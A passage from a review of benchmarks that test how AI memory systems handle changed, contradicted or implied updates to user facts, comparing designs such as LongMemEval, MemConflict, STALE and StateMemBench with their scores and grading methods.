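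Multi-hop scores are hard to interpret unless they are broken down by type of error. *MoM* offers one way to do this for single-hop questions, counting an answer as stale only if it is wrong and matches an earlier value of the same item. It excludes questions whose item never changed or whose gold answer isn't the final value, which leaves only 64 to 71 of the 100 single-hop questions per list. Multi-hop questions would need the same test at every link. Experiments that control which statements reach the answering model provide part of this breakdown, as do attempted repairs. *MemTxn* (2026), for example, hides superseded statements from the answering model, which helps more with single-hop than with multi-hop questions. If stale statements were the main obstacle in longer chains, hiding them should have helped there at least as much.

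## Tests built from simulated conversations in which facts and preferences change

Users don't number their statements, and someone who has moved house is more likely to ask an assistant about a new electricity contract than to say that their old address is out of date. Several research groups therefore test memory systems on simulated chat histories, in which a language model plays the user and mentions the change while asking for something else.

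Most of these tests are built the same way. Researchers pick an attribute of an invented user, such as home city, and prepare an old and a new statement about it. A language model writes a separate chat session containing each statement. The researchers place the two sessions some distance apart among dozens of others, give the system the full history in order, and ask a question whose answer depends on the change.

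### Explicit updates in LongMemEval

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about simulated conversations, 78 of them on "knowledge updates". The others cover recall from a single session, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about dates, and recognizing that the user never mentioned the thing in question. Later benchmarks have reused its filler sessions.

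Human experts wrote the questions and the statements that answer them, starting from suggestions by Llama 3 70B. The model playing the user had instructions to reveal each fact indirectly, so a user who has bought a car might ask for help with car insurance. The experts then edited the sessions by hand. Each question comes with a history of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and about 1.5 million tokens, spread over 500 sessions, in the longer version.

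In one update question, a user mentions a family trip to Hawaii last month and, in a later session, one to Paris last week. The question is "Where did I go on my most recent family trip?" and the gold answer is Paris. The words "most recent" give the system the last-write rule, much as the instruction about serial numbers does in FactConsolidation. It also remains true that the user went to Hawaii, so a system that stores both trips with their dates doesn't need to revise either record.

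In a pilot test on much shorter histories, GPT-4o answered 92% of questions correctly when it read the conversations directly. ChatGPT, using the same model with its own memory feature, answered 58% correctly, and the assistant platform Coze answered 33%. These scores cover all question types and come from old models, so they are weak evidence about updates in particular. Wu and colleagues also found that compressing conversations into individual facts lowered overall accuracy because details were lost, which is consistent with what Bao and colleagues later saw on numbered lists.

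The overall LongMemEval score is a poor measure of how often a system gives stale answers, since a system could get all 78 update questions wrong and still score 84%. *StaleBench* (2026) similarly argues that broad memory benchmarks dilute the effect of stale retrieval. BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, has separate questions on updates, contradictions and instructions.

Each of the 78 questions involves a single explicit update, and the newer statement is always true, applicable, and specific about the new value. Even a perfect score would not show how a system handles updates that lack any of these properties.

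### False contradictions and conditional preferences in MemConflict

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dropped the first two of those assumptions. It simulated 12 users whose histories run from January 2022 to December 2025 and average 52 sessions and about 204,000 tokens. There are about 124 questions per user: roughly 91 on true updates ("dynamic conflicts"), 17 on false contradictions ("static conflicts"), and 17 on preferences that hold only under a condition ("conditional conflicts").

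The true updates involve attributes that ordinarily change, such as a person's job, city or health. At most two attributes change in one session, and the software rejects implausible sequences. The false contradictions involve attributes that the designers treat as fixed, such as birthplace and family background. The user states the true value in one session and a different value 10 to 45 sessions later. In between, the designers insert similar facts about friends or relatives, so a system also has to track whose birthplace it has stored.

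The following examples are constructed, apart from the coffee and milk, which come from the paper.

| Kind of conflict | Earlier statement | Later statement | Question | Gold answer | Answer from the newest statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True update | Lives in Lyon | Has moved to Oslo | Where does the user live? | Oslo | Oslo |
| False contradiction | Born in Turin | Born in Genoa | Where was the user born? | Turin | Genoa |
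| Conditional preference | Coffee in the morning | Milk in the evening | When does the user like coffee? | In the morning | None, if milk has replaced coffee |

A system that always trusts the newest statement handles the move to Oslo correctly. It fails on the birthplace because the newest statement is false, and on the drinks because both statements are true and replacing one with the other deletes a preference that still holds. It could easily make the same mistake with the invoices over 5,000 euros.

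The gold answers for false contradictions are disputable. People can't change where they were born, but they can misspeak the first time, so the second statement might be the correction. The benchmark's designers know that Genoa is false because they wrote it to be false. A memory system has only two incompatible statements from the same person, and trusting the first is a convention, much like trusting the last. In practice, it would often be sensible to ask the person which is correct.

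*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) covers this situation with 541 cases in which the memories don't settle the matter. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received all the relevant memories and some distractors. They were better at noticing and diagnosing the conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking the user to clarify.

The conditional questions have a different weakness. Each one names a preference and asks for its condition, as in "When does the user like coffee?" This tests whether the memory system stored the condition, but not whether an assistant would apply it unprompted, such as by offering coffee at eight in the morning, as it would need to in actual use.

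### How six memory systems did

Tao and colleagues tested Mem0 and five other memory systems, using gpt-5.0-mini wherever a system needed a language model. A-Mem keeps linked notes, and LangMem is a toolkit for extracting and consolidating memories. Letta gives an agent a managed hierarchy of memory. Memobase maintains a structured profile with a timeline of events, and MemOS treats memories as resources with explicit rules for storing and retrieving them.

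In each cell below, the left number is the percentage of correct answers, and the right number is how often the top three retrieved items included one that supports the gold answer.

| System | True updates: correct / retrieved (%) | False contradictions: correct / retrieved (%) | Conditional preferences: correct / retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38 / 55 | 44 / 57 | 84 / 89 |
| Letta | 40 / 54 | 22 / 42 | 84 / 90 |
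| A-Mem | 36 / 52 | 26 / 36 | 71 / 81 |
| Mem0 | 12 / 20 | 19 / 29 | 77 / 82 |
| Memobase | 41 / 59 | 42 / 53 | 24 / 30 |
| LangMem | 50 / 78 | 19 / 32 | 16 / 20 |

LangMem's results come closest to those expected from the last-write rule. It scored highest on true updates and lowest on conditional preferences, and it tied with Mem0 for lowest on false contradictions. Mem0, by contrast, scored 77% on conditional preferences and only 12% on true updates. Averaging the three types would hide both patterns.

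MemOS had the best average score. Zhiyu Li, who co-wrote *MemConflict*, is also the first author of the paper that introduced MemOS. An independent run would therefore be useful, though the overlap doesn't make the scores wrong.

Some of the correct answers may be lucky. Tao and colleagues also asked the systems whether the history contained contradictory statements, and no system recognized more than 25% of the false contradictions. Memobase recognized 7% but gave the right value 42% of the time. A system that missed the second statement would also return the first, so a correct birthplace doesn't show that the system compared the two.

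Most wrong answers occurred because the supporting item wasn't among the top three retrieved. The main exception is LangMem on true updates, which retrieved the right item for 78% of questions but answered 50% correctly. So at least 28% of its answers were wrong even though the answering model had the right item, and the share is higher if some correct answers came without it.

The retrieval measure records whether the valid statement came back but ignores any superseded statements returned with it. *StaleBench* shows that these can affect answers. It compares two policies for deciding whether a fact is already stored. Both returned the same top-ranked statement for all 468 questions and differed only in the other items they supplied, yet the answering model's accuracy differed by 65.6 points when the items carried no dates. The amount of stale material in the top five predicted which policy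 would give better answers far more reliably than whether the current statement came first.

Tao and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time. Lengthening the histories with unrelated talk lowered scores, as did moving the conflicting statements from 5–10 sessions apart to 20–25. Removing the facts about friends and relatives raised every system's score, but the gaps between systems remained. Vaguer questions lowered each system's score by only one to three points on average.

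Newer answering models may do better on false information. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) adapts tests from experimental psychology, including one on misinformation. With GPT-5.6 answering, scores on that test ranged from 34% for Mem0 to 92% for a system called Cognee, on a suite of 40 fairly short episodes. Every system was much worse at identifying the source of a value than at giving the current value. This is a particular problem with false contradictions, because without the source a system has little basis for deciding which of two statements to believe.

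### Changes that the user never announces

In *MemConflict*, the user states the new value outright. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes this help as well. In its opening example, a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the same user says, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday." The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but it clearly means that an assistant shouldn't plan a bike commute now.

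Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. Let $m_o$ be the old statement, $v_o(a)$ the value it supports for some attribute $a$ of the user, $m_n$ the new statement, and $\mathcal{K}$ general knowledge of the world. The new statement has to make the old value untenable:

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

In addition, no statement after $m_o$, including $m_n$, may explicitly withdraw the old value. Both "I no longer cycle" and "actually, I now take the bus" would count as explicit.

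Half the scenarios concern a single attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, which Chao and colleagues call propagated conflicts, a change in one attribute casts doubt on another, as the broken leg does on the commute. These resemble the dependency rules in *MEME*, except that the user never states the rule. Under Jung and colleagues' definition, the commute would become uncertain. The scoring in *STALE* is compatible with this, because a model answering a direct question only has to recognize that the old information may no longer hold.

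The line between explicit and implied updates is less sharp than the definition suggests, since the remark about Paris in LongMemEval doesn't withdraw anything either. *STALE* is harder because the instructions for writing the new statement also ban any mention of objects or situations from the old one, which removes the shared words a search could use.

The inference is sometimes doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, a user has settled into life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user has left Portland, but they might be on holiday in Arizona. Human reviewers were told to reject scenarios that depend on loose association, but this one evidently seemed strong enough to illustrate the definition.

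### How STALE works

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, 200 of each kind, drawn from 104 attributes in ten areas of life. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the old statements, GPT-5.2 wrote the new ones and screened the pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions. Members of the research team reviewed and corrected the results. Each history has 50 sessions and about 152,000 tokens. The filler sessions come from LongMemEval, and a model checked them for accidental clues.

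Each scenario has three questions. For a user who used to cycle to the office and now has a leg in a cast, they are roughly:

- **Direct question:** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise:** Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route could they take tomorrow?
- **Everyday request:** I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. What is the best way to get there?

The everyday request mentions neither the bike nor the leg. It is the closest of the three to normal use, and the assistant passes only if its advice fits the new situation. The assistant fails if its advice is too vague to show whether it remembered the cast.

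A broken leg heals, so the date of the question matters. *STALE* used a model to estimate how long each new state would last and set the question within that time. This avoids unfair questions, but it means *STALE* never tests whether an assistant goes back to suggesting the bike once the leg has healed, just as the sales reports should resume in September.

### Scores on STALE

The first five rows of the table show models that read the history without a memory system. The other rows show memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. Each score except the overall averages covers 200 answers.

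| Model or system | Same attribute: direct / premise / request (%) | Propagated: direct / premise / request (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 1.5 / 42 | 25 / 1.5 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
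| LightMem | 52.5 / 1 / 23.5 | 21.5 / 0.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 1 / 22 | 3.5 / 0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10 / 0 / 19 | 3 / 1 / 3 | 6.0 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

A model can evidently recognize that a memory is out of date and still fail to act on that information. Qwen3.5-27B recognized 76% of the single-attribute changes when asked directly, but took them into account in only 39% of everyday requests. Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system.

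Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92% on direct questions but 30% on questions that falsely assumed the old state still held, and most of the others scored close to zero on the second kind. Part of this drop may come from a reasonable habit of deferring to whoever is asking. If a user wrote, "Since I cycle every day, plan me a route", that message would be the newest evidence about their cycling, and it might mean that the leg has healed. But Chao and colleagues phrase the question as if it came from a third person who has missed the news, which makes deferring less reasonable. The assistant can pass without refusing, as long as its answer mentions the cast.

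GPT-5.4's scores are oddly low, about half those of Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model. On propagated conflicts, it also did better on everyday requests than on direct questions. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that performance also depends on following instructions and finding information in long texts. The ranking probably reflects these skills as much as any ability to revise beliefs.

Most of the memory systems did no better than GPT-4o-mini reading the history directly. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o-mini, because the full history exceeded its context window and Chao and colleagues removed only filler sessions to make it fit. LightMem was the only existing memory system that beat GPT-4o-mini, so they examined how LightMem failed.

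The new statement usually reached the answering model. It was among LightMem's top 20 items for 77.5% of direct and false-premise questions and 67.8% of everyday requests. Even in those cases, the model wrongly answered 56% of the direct questions, 99% of the false-premise questions and 79% of the everyday requests. The problem began during maintenance, when LightMem stored a new statement and looked up the three most related memories. These included the old statement in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

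In one scenario, a user moves from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, LightMem's answering model said that the user had moved to Austin. When the question assumed that the user lived in Seattle, its wording moved the old Seattle memory back to first place in the ranking, and the best Austin memory ranked tenth. The answer then opened with advice about Seattle.

Chao and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion in the two Qwen models by measuring attention, meaning how strongly a model draws on one passage while processing another. When processing the final question, the models drew on both the old and the new session. When processing the new session, however, they drew on the old one hardly more than on unrelated text. The models seem to weigh the two statements when the question arrives, with little sign that they reconciled them earlier. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that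 attention is only suggestive evidence.

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, reconciles new statements with old memories during ingestion. It files each memory under a fixed scheme of topics, such as health and transport. When a new statement arrives, a language model identifies which other topics it might affect and labels each old memory as active, stale or in need of replacement. If the old value is no longer safe to rely on but the new one is unknown, CUPMem marks the slot as unknown. When it receives a question, it checks the question's premise against these labels.

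This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, with the largest gains on false premises. On everyday requests it reached only 32% and 43%, below what Gemini 3.1 Pro scored by reading the whole history. Labelling a memory as stale is evidently easier than using the change to give good advice, at least with a weak answering model. *TRACE* (2026) later reported scores of about 90% on propagated conflicts, using a Gemini model and its own method of tracking which memories remain valid. With scores that high, it is unlikely that many of the gold answers are unreachable, as many are on the longest FactConsolidation list.

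### Why the everyday request is hard

To answer an everyday request, a memory system has to identify a relevant fact even when nothing in the question resembles it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) isolates this step with 125 tasks that contain no overrides. When the stored fact was in the context window, GPT-5-mini applied it in 84% of tasks. The memory systems recalled the fact 76% to 100% of the time when asked for it directly, but retrieved it for at most 12% of the indirect questions. The answering model has the general knowledge to link a cast to a commute, but it receives only the facts that retrieval has already selected.

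A related problem occurs without any user memory. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) asked web-searching agents for recommendations where a recent event had ruled out the obvious choice, such as a museum that has temporarily closed. The agents scored up to 27.5 points lower than when asked about the event itself. In more than half the failures, they hadn't searched to see whether the relevant fact had changed.

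A study of nine models and 27,720 test items reportedly found an even wider gap between explicit and implied changes of preference. The figures come secondhand from Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a post on an AI-written blog that doesn't name the paper's authors or the models. According to Barlark, the models followed explicit changes almost perfectly but got only 2.2% to 13.3% of implied ones right, while people got 93.3%. Some models worked out in their reasoning what an event meant for the user but still chose the old preference.

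Presenting the same items as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation reportedly raised accuracy by 52 points. It also made models more likely to override preferences that users stated explicitly. If the result holds up, a score on implied updates depends heavily on how the tester words the prompt, and any fix needs a check for whether models wrongly override explicit preferences.

*STALE* doesn't check whether an assistant keeps beliefs that are still true. Every scenario contains a real change, so the right answer to every direct question is that the old belief no longer holds or may no longer hold. An assistant that doubted all its memories would do very well on these questions but would be frustrating to use. The false contradictions in *MemConflict* help catch systems that overwrite memories too readily, but they cover only a narrow set of fixed facts. A better test would pair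 the broken leg scenario with one in which a sprained wrist healed before the question, or one in which nobody got hurt in a basketball game.

### Repeated revisions and longer histories

Each *STALE* scenario has one old statement and one new one. Other benchmarks use harder histories. LongMINT includes many revisions that interfere with one another, so the system has to find the current value among many outdated ones.

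Memora covers months of history, and its metric penalizes the use of superseded memories. This closes the loophole that Wang and colleagues found in FactConsolidation's scoring.

EverMemBench has histories of about a million tokens. Models reached only 26% on its multi-hop questions even when they received the right evidence, so better retrieval alone could not have fixed the wrong answers. LangMem's result on true updates is similar in this respect, except that the memory system had chosen the list containing the supporting item.

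### Simulated users and model graders

In simulated conversations, researchers know when each fact or preference changes, such as when a user moves to Austin, because they write the changes themselves. They can also lengthen a history or move two statements further apart without changing the correct answer. *MemConflict* relies on this for its comparisons of distance and distractors. With real chat logs, someone would first have to determine what each user wanted at each moment, and the users might disagree with those conclusions.

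These scores don't estimate how often assistants give stale answers in practice, because the mix of scenarios wasn't chosen to match real use. The published designs also don't establish how often users announce a change, imply it or leave the assistant to find out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55% on *STALE* is an average over six kinds of deliberately difficult question. The filler sessions come from a different source than the invented user's statements, so the history doesn't describe one person's life. Real histories contain repeated small clues, such as several later mentions of Austin, which might make a change easier to notice.

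Another limit of *MemConflict* is that its roughly 200 questions on false contradictions come from only 12 simulated users, so the two-point difference between MemOS and Memobase on those questions means very little.

Replies to open requests don't have a single correct wording, so most of these tests use a language model to grade them. In *STALE*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded every answer, including its own. Chao and colleagues compared 240 of its decisions with human judgments and found 95.8% agreement. When the grader erred, it was mostly too strict. For everyday requests, it accepted 35 of the 42 answers that people found acceptable and none that they rejected, so the published scores on those requests may be somewhat too low. The check covered only answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and memory systems may fail in ways that the grader handles less well.

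Agreement between two model graders is weaker evidence than human review. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same 2,705 replies, and their totals had a correlation of 0.84. The graders broadly agreed on which replies were better, but they could make the same mistakes, and a correlation doesn't show whether one gave higher scores than the other. Tao and colleagues had people review the model's judgments, which is safer and feasible with about 1,500 questions per system.

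The age of these scores also limits the conclusions they can support. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. They classed 44% as expired and another 34% as weakened. The expired findings include models' difficulty finding facts in the middle of long texts and their tendency to drop correct answers when challenged, both of which could contribute to low scores on *STALE*. The newest models in the *STALE* table date from March 2026, and the memory systems it tested ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was already old by then.

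## Tests built from a program of rule changes

Most of the tests so far change one thing at a time. When several overrides interact, handwritten gold answers become unreliable, so two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 compute them by replaying the rule changes.

### How StateMemBench builds a scenario

Fan and colleagues released StateMemBench in August 2026. It computes each gold answer from a program of rules, updates, scoped exceptions, commitments and retractions before any dialogue exists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes the conversation from instructions such as "in session 14 the user must state they have received a bonus of $7540". Software checks that every necessary fact appears in the right session and that no banned phrase appears, and the model rewrites any conversation that fails.

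The scenarios involve shopping, personal finance and research projects. Their vocabulary comes from public data, but the designers sample the values independently, so a model can't answer from its training as it could if asked for the capital of India. The user also states every dependency explicitly, so the model doesn't have to infer, for example, that a broken leg rules out cycling.

In one finance scenario, the user sets a rule for a quarterly bonus. Below $1,900 it stays in checking, up to $4,000 it goes to a travel fund, up to $6,200 it goes towards the car loan, and anything higher goes into a Roth, a US retirement account. A bonus of $7,017 arrives, and the user announces emphatically that they are maxing out the Roth. Several sessions later, they mention in passing that the new bonus is $1,517. The final question is whether they will max the Roth "like last time". The correct answer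 is no, because a bonus below $1,900 stays in checking.

Each of the 190 short scenarios has 18 sessions, with about 165 turns and 3,000 tokens in total, and one question. Another 44 scenarios combine three such threads into a single conversation of about 600 turns and 7,000 to 15,000 tokens, with one question about each thread. In total, there are 234 scenarios and 322 graded questions. Even the long conversations fit easily in a current context window.

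### Lazy readers and five kinds of failure

Fan and colleagues run several lazy policies alongside full replay, each with a different shortcut. One uses the most recent mention, while others use the most frequent value, repeat a stated total without recomputing it, or drop an earlier decision too readily. A scenario's failure mode depends on which shortcuts disagree with full replay.

The status, salience and sequence examples below are shortened from the paper. The other two are constructed.

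| Failure mode | History | Question | Gold answer | Trap answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status: an old commitment outlives its basis | The bonus rule above, a loud decision for the Roth, then a bonus of $1,517 | Max the Roth like last time? | Leave it in checking | Max the Roth |
| Salience: a more prominent value wins | The model with the best F1 (an accuracy measure) heads the table. BERT has 0.448, and the team keeps calling it their reference point. Logistic regression rises from 0.338 to 0.695 | Which model heads the table? | Logistic regression | BERT |
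| Sequence: a total isn't recomputed | 10 snack packs a week, so 20 for two weeks. Later, 7 a week | How many for the two-week trip? | 14 | 20 |
| Compound: several mechanisms interact | Orders above 15 packs go to the warehouse, smaller ones to the corner shop. The two-week order was 20 packs, then the weekly amount drops from 10 to 7 | Where does the two-week order go? | Corner shop | Warehouse |
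| Anti-trap: the old decision still holds | The user puts the bonus in the travel fund, then remarks that a colleague uses a Roth | Where does the bonus go? | Travel fund | Roth |

The anti-trap scenarios are the controls that *STALE* lacks. A system that doubts every old decision will fail them.

The boundaries between the modes are blurry. By definition, nothing is superseded in a salience scenario, but in the published example the logistic regression score is superseded, and BERT had been the correct headline until then. The example would fit equally well under status.

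In the bonus and F1 examples, the rule stays the same and the system has to apply it to a new value. This is closer to a dependency rule than to an override such as "from now on, put every bonus towards the car loan". The programs also include scoped exceptions and retractions, and the status mode covers exceptions that lapse. However, the published scores are broken down by failure mode and subject area, so they don't show how well systems handle exceptions and retractions in particular.

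For each question, the designers prepare three or four plausible answers, including the gold answer and the trap answer. The system under test doesn't see these and replies in free form. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro then matches the reply to one of the prepared answers or to none, which separates trap answers from other mistakes.

### Scores on StateMemBench

The retrieval and memory systems in this table all used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the answering model. All models ran with reasoning switched off.

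| System | All 322 (%) | Status (%) | Salience (%) | Sequence (%) | Compound (%) | Anti-trap (%) | Gave the trap answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano, full context | 27.7 | 17 | 57 | 15 | 11 | 62 | 49 |
| Embedding retrieval | 20.5 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 100 | 55 |
| A-Mem | 19.9 | 6 | 0 | 26 | 2 | 95 | 56 |
| Mem0 | 17.7 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 95 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full context | 14.9 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 64 | 64 |
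| BM25 | 14.3 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 87 | 60 |

GPT-5.4-Nano was the best of the four models tested with full context. StateMem, a memory method from the same paper, reached 36.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

With full context, most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors were trap answers. It gave the trap answer to 206 of the 322 questions, the correct answer to 48 and something else to 68. The trap answer is usually a superseded value, but in the anti-trap scenarios it is the answer a reader would reach by discarding too much information.

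The anti-trap questions inflate the memory systems' scores. A system that always repeated the most firmly established value would get all 39 of them right and nearly everything else wrong. Embedding retrieval came close to this, as 39 of its 66 correct answers were to anti-trap questions. On the other 283 questions, the memory systems' apparent lead over full context mostly disappears. Embedding retrieval and A-Mem each got 27 right (9.5%), DeepSeek-V4-Flash with full context got 23 (8.1%) and Mem0 got 20 (7.1%). GPT-5.4-Nano still did much better, with 65 (23%), largely because of the salience questions.

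Supplying more items didn't help either. On a subset of 60 questions, BM25 scored 20% whether it returned 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, and Mem0 stayed between 25% and 27%.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash with full context scored 13% on the short scenarios and 17% on the long ones, although longer conversations should be harder. Embedding retrieval also scored higher on the long scenarios, rising from 17% to 26%, while GPT-5.4-Nano fell from 31% to about 23%. The mix of failure modes may differ between the two sets, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of length.

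All the scores are low partly because of how Fan and colleagues selected the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the relevant sessions, had to find the gold answer in at least two thirds of its attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, then had to fall for the trap in at least three of five attempts at the full conversation, or give the correct answer if the scenario was an anti-trap. Because the questions were chosen to fool a small model, a system that scores 15% on them could make such errors much less often in ordinary conversations. Comparisons between systems are safer than the absolute scores, although each system had only one run.

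Fan and colleagues did not run the test on any frontier model. The other full-context models were Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 14.9% and 9.7%. Sonnet 4.6's success in the selection step suggests a stronger model can usually resolve the rules once it has the relevant sessions, but nobody has measured how the best models of December 2026 do on the whole conversations. Two memory systems, LightMem and MemoryOS, scored below 3%, mostly because they returned too little for the model to give a recognizable answer. Fan and colleagues suspect their own integration may be at fault and leave both systems out of their comparisons.

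### Stale answers with all the evidence supplied

Fan and colleagues also looked for state drift in LongMemEval, using a version that supplies every session needed for the answer, so retrieval can't fail. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 questions that span several sessions and got 36 wrong. Two model judges agreed that 16 of the 36 errors (44%) came from using a stale or incomplete version of the facts. Ten others came from questions the model should have declined to answer, and nine were answers in the wrong form.

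The judges often disagreed. The DeepSeek judge labelled 23 of the 36 errors as drift and GPT-4o labelled 20, but they gave the same verdict on only 25. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.69 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.37$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people then labelled 12 errors from this and other benchmarks, a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. The model judge had labelled six of these errors as drift, while one person gave that label to one error and the other gave it to three. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their drift rates as upper bounds, which seems right.

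Drift also covers more than overrides. In the paper's detailed example, a user has three fish tanks but mentions one of them only once because it belongs to a friend's child. When asked how many tanks there are, the model forgets that one and answers two, though no update had replaced or cancelled anything. Drift explained 10 of the 14 errors on questions that combine several sessions but only two of the eight on knowledge updates, so this experiment contains just two confirmed cases of drift on questions specifically about changed facts.

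Fan and colleagues argue that a lack of reasoning doesn't cause drift, because the model scored 84% on 50 questions with reasoning off and 76% with it on. But chance could easily explain that difference, and results from access logs suggest the opposite conclusion.

### An access log with ranked sources

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, replaced conversation with a log of numbered events. The question is always whether a particular service may write to a particular resource now. The model receives five rules:

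- The security office outranks access administration, which outranks the operations console. A grant, withdrawal or reconfirmation has no effect if a higher-ranked source made the decision that currently stands.
- A grant with a stated end stops applying after it.
- A service may write if it holds a current grant or belongs to a group that does.
- Some resources also require an open change window, and windows start closed.
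- Without an applicable grant, the answer is no.

The ranking defeats the last-write rule. If the operations console withdraws access that the security office granted, the newest statement changes nothing.

The logs come in pairs that differ only in the order of the decisive events or in one detail of them, so that the correct answer is yes for one log and no for the other. A model that always refuses scores 50%. All percentages below are balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on cases the model should approve and cases it should deny.

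Given the full log, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 83% after eight events to 48% after 256, although 256 events total only about 7,000 tokens. Letting phi-4 list the relevant events before answering raised its score from 59% to 88% at 64 events and from 51% to 68% at 256.

The errors tend to be wrongful refusals. In one family of cases, a source grants access, then withdraws it, then reconfirms it. At 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B refused 11 of the 19 cases it should have approved, and the 7B version refused 15. An alarming withdrawal aimed at a different service was enough to make the smaller model refuse.

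Models did worse when the log was longer or included events about other services. Raising the number of changes to the same permission from 3 to 17 had no detectable effect. The models seem to have trouble picking out the relevant events from the rest of the log.

### Do these tests restore an earlier rule?

Guo and Guo compared their design with eight earlier benchmarks, relying on each paper's own description. These are the entries for the benchmarks discussed so far.

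| Benchmark | Program computes the gold answer | Reinstatement after withdrawal | Ranked sources | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMemBench | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| *STALE* | No | No | No | No |
| Memora | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| MemoryAgentBench | No | No | No | No |
| LongMemEval | No | No | No | No |
| Access log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison naturally favours the benchmark whose designers chose the columns. No benchmark, including theirs, has a clear yes in the last column, which records whether the history comes from real logs.

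Even the access log doesn't cover a case like the sales reports, which should resume in September. When a temporary grant expires, the answer defaults to no, even if the service had a permanent grant before the temporary one replaced it. Withdrawals have no end date, so the log can't include a rule like "no access in August", and access returns only when a later event explicitly restores it.

The change windows come closest to a suspension. Closing a window blocks writing but leaves the grant in place, and reopening the window makes the same grant usable again, much as "the freeze is lifted" restores the earlier travel rules. In a separate set of tests, about shipments waiting for export, even a revoked customs clearance can be reinstated with its original time limit, so the system has to keep the clearance and its limit in memory after the revocation.

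*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* introduces ValidityMem-530, a synthetic benchmark with 100 questions about values that change and then revert, and 120 about statements that are valid only for a fixed period. If the user reverts a value by stating the old one again, a system can answer correctly with the last-write rule, which uses the most recent value. StateMemBench's status scenarios are therefore the clearest candidates for testing whether a system returns to an earlier rule when an exception expires by itself, but the benchmark does not score this separately.

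Restoring a rule is also hard to specify. Guo and Guo gave the policy and the update format to a coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, and asked it to write its own replay program. The agent's program gave different results from theirs on 257 of 2,000 histories, all involving reinstatement. The format didn't specify what a reconfirmation does to a withdrawn grant, and the agent assumed that it reaffirms whatever decision is in force. Changing that one choice removed all the differences.

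### When an explicit state beats the full log

Guo and Guo's alternative is to give the answering model a list of what is currently true instead of the log. The list includes facts such as which services have access and which windows are open. To produce it, a language model converts each event into a structured update, and ordinary code applies the rules. Qwen2.5-14B converted 35,743 of 35,744 events correctly.

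| Answering model | 256 events: log / state (%) | 1,024 events: log / state (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 / 94 | 55 / 92 |
| QwQ-32B | 85 / 98 | 52 / – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 / 99 | 87 / 99 |

They define a model's operational horizon as the shortest log at which the explicit state wins clearly. With $A_{\text{state}}(T)$ and $A_{\text{log}}(T)$ as the two accuracies after $T$ events,

$$H_{0.10} = \min\{\,T : A_{\text{state}}(T) - A_{\text{log}}(T) \geq 0.10\,\}$$

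and the 95% interval for the difference must also lie above zero. The horizon is 256 events or fewer for Qwen2.5-72B and QwQ-32B. For gpt-oss-120b it is about 1,024. At 512 events the lead was seven points, and at 1,024 it was 12 points in one run and nine in another, so the strongest model had only just reached its horizon. On the shipment logs, gpt-oss-120b read 256 events almost perfectly but fell to 72% at 1,024, against 100% with the state.

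A log of 1,024 events is about 25,000 tokens, a small fraction of the largest context windows. But Guo and Guo tested no proprietary frontier model as a reader. The horizon clearly varies by model, so the best models of December 2026 may not reach theirs until the log is far longer.

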